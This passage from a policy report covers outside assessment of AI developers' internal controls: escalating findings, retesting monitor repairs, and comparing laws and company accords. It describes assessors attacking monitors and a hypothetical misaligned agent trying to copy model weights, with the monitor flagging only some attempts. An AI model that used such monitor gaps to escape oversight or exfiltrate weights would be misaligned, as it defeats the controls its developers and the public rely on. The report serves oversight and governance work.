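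Agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware also oblige OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission when they make safety and security decisions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring. That should make it harder to justify postponing a repair for commercial reasons. But the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a director could sincerely argue that the delay caused by a repair would let a less careful rival get ahead.

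Escalation to government is the last step and the least developed. A confidentiality agreement may forbid the assessor to contact officials, and the officials may lack the expertise to understand the finding or the power to order a fix. The agreement should name a government body that the assessor may contact after a set date. It would be sensible for a missed deadline to send the finding to the next level automatically, so that nobody can block it by not replying. This would sometimes send a trivial dispute to a busy board, but that seems a minor drawback.

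Charnock and colleagues also want the developer to publish a follow-up report listing the recommendations it will adopt, with a plan and regular updates on progress. The report can omit the details of an unrepaired flaw and still show how many serious findings remain open and how long they have been open.

### Why repairs need retesting

METR has not checked OpenAI's statement that it patched the production flaws found in the summer's test of its monitoring. There is no particular reason to think the statement was false, but engineers can sincerely believe they have fixed a flaw when they have blocked only the one attack they were shown. The statement also doesn't cover any flaws that didn't affect production.

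To test a repair, the assessor should first repeat the original attack, then try variations that use the same weakness. The assessor also needs to confirm that every copy of the monitor has the new code and that the repair hasn't weakened something else. For example, a stricter filter might block the attack but also discard genuine alarms.

A few failed attempts after a repair may be weak evidence that it worked. If an attack succeeded one time in ten before the repair, there is a 59% chance that five attempts would all fail even if the repair did nothing. It takes 29 consecutive failures to bring that chance below 5%. A model can easily run 29 attempts, but a person might need several days, so the original agreement should reserve time for retests. Otherwise, the assessors may have lost their accounts and moved on by the time the repair is ready.

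Until the retest, a report should list the flaw as "repaired according to the developer" and reserve "repair confirmed" for repairs the assessor has checked. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a second monitor assessment, which would be a good time to check the summer's repairs.

### What the law and the accord require

Most outside assessment so far has been voluntary, but some governments have begun to require parts of it. The White House also released an accord with AI companies on 29 September 2026. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the accord calls on developers to have outside auditors or evaluators assess whether their internal controls work. In Congress, a discussion draft called the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* includes a section on independent audits.

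| Measure | Status | What it asks of developers | Role of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but need not use any |
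| Illinois SB 315 | State law of 2026 | Large developers publish a safety framework, including how they use third parties to assess risks and the effectiveness of safeguards | A third party audits compliance every year |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Voluntary code, published in July 2025, that helps companies show they comply with the EU AI Act | Signatories evaluate their most capable models for systemic risks | Independent external evaluators also evaluate the models, with some exceptions |
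| White House accord | Company commitments from September 2026 | Companies monitor risks and set up internal controls, and an independent board committee oversees findings and responses | Auditors or evaluators assess whether the controls work |
| Federal discussion draft | Dated 2 June 2026 and not law | Would include rules on transparency and retaliation against whistleblowers | Would include audits by independent verification organisations |

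SB 53 comes closest to this subject in one respect, because it specifically covers internal use. It requires a developer's framework to address the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. But the developer writes both the risk assessment and the summary, so the state receives the kind of assurance that an outside assessor is supposed to check.

The EU Code requires outside evaluators, but mainly to test models. A signatory could meet that requirement with tests through an API, which reveal almost nothing about the permissions or monitoring of the developer's internal agents. One exception covers signatories that searched early but found no qualified evaluator, so a shortage of experts can weaken the requirement. The AI Act's duties for the models covered by the Code have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026.

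The accord focuses on whether the controls work, which is the most relevant question. However, Desai notes that it doesn't define who is qualified to assess this, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality, such as a narrow review by a firm that helped design the controls and months of hostile testing. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the objection is correct.

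### Following the rules and stopping an agent

A company can pass an audit of its compliance with laws and policies but fail a test of whether its controls would stop or notice a misaligned agent, or vice versa.

Suppose a developer's policy requires a person to review every serious flag within 15 hours. An auditor checks 200 flags, finds that reviewers met the deadline each time, and reports full compliance. An assessor then stages 50 attempts to copy model weights, and the monitor flags only ten. Both findings are accurate because the policy doesn't cover attempts that the monitor misses.

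Illinois's audit covers compliance with the section of the law that contains the audit requirement. An auditor could check that the company has a framework and that it describes the company's use of third parties, as the law requires. This is useful because a public promise means little if nobody checks it. But the audit needn't include any staged attacks. If auditors hold companies to their own frameworks, cautious lawyers might also remove specific promises, because vague ones are easier to keep.

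The two kinds of work also need different people. Desai says technical evaluators understand model behaviour and attacks, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance and evidence. A new joint offering from AICPA, the US accountants' body, and the company AIUC pairs a conventional SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. A similar combination would suit internal agents, provided the technical tests used the developer's live controls.

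### Voluntary or compulsory?

Nearly everything known about these controls comes from voluntary assessment. METR could try new attacks at Anthropic without waiting for a regulator to approve a method, and staff helped because someone at the company had wanted the exercise. Assessors are still working out how to test a monitor well, so a law that specified the details of testing now might require outdated tests for years.

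A voluntary scheme is weak because the developer can refuse assessment, choose a more lenient assessor or decline to invite the same one back. METR offered a silent exit partly because it needed companies to take part. A legal right of entry would remove much of the pressure on assessors to accommodate developers, and would also cover companies that never volunteer.

Making assessments mandatory would not ensure that they are good, though. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed system could overlook the most important risks or do more to protect AI companies than people. A company that had passed a weak mandatory audit could cite the certificate in its defense after an incident. The companion overview, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), adds that it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations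 that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

Staffing is another limit. If a law required each of ten developers to host a permanent team as large as Apollo Research's at OpenAI, assessors would need 60 people with rare skills, not counting reviewers. Developers can usually pay such people more than assessors can. A sudden requirement might therefore fill the teams with auditors who can check documents but not attack a monitor.

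It is probably best for the law to set the conditions for an assessment and leave the methods to the assessor. A law could require the largest developers to admit a qualified assessor, forbid them to veto findings or punish staff who cooperate, and let the assessor report directly to the board and a named government body. Lawmakers can write these rules without knowing the best way to test a sandbox. The assessor could publish the reasons for its choice of tests and change the tests as agents improve.
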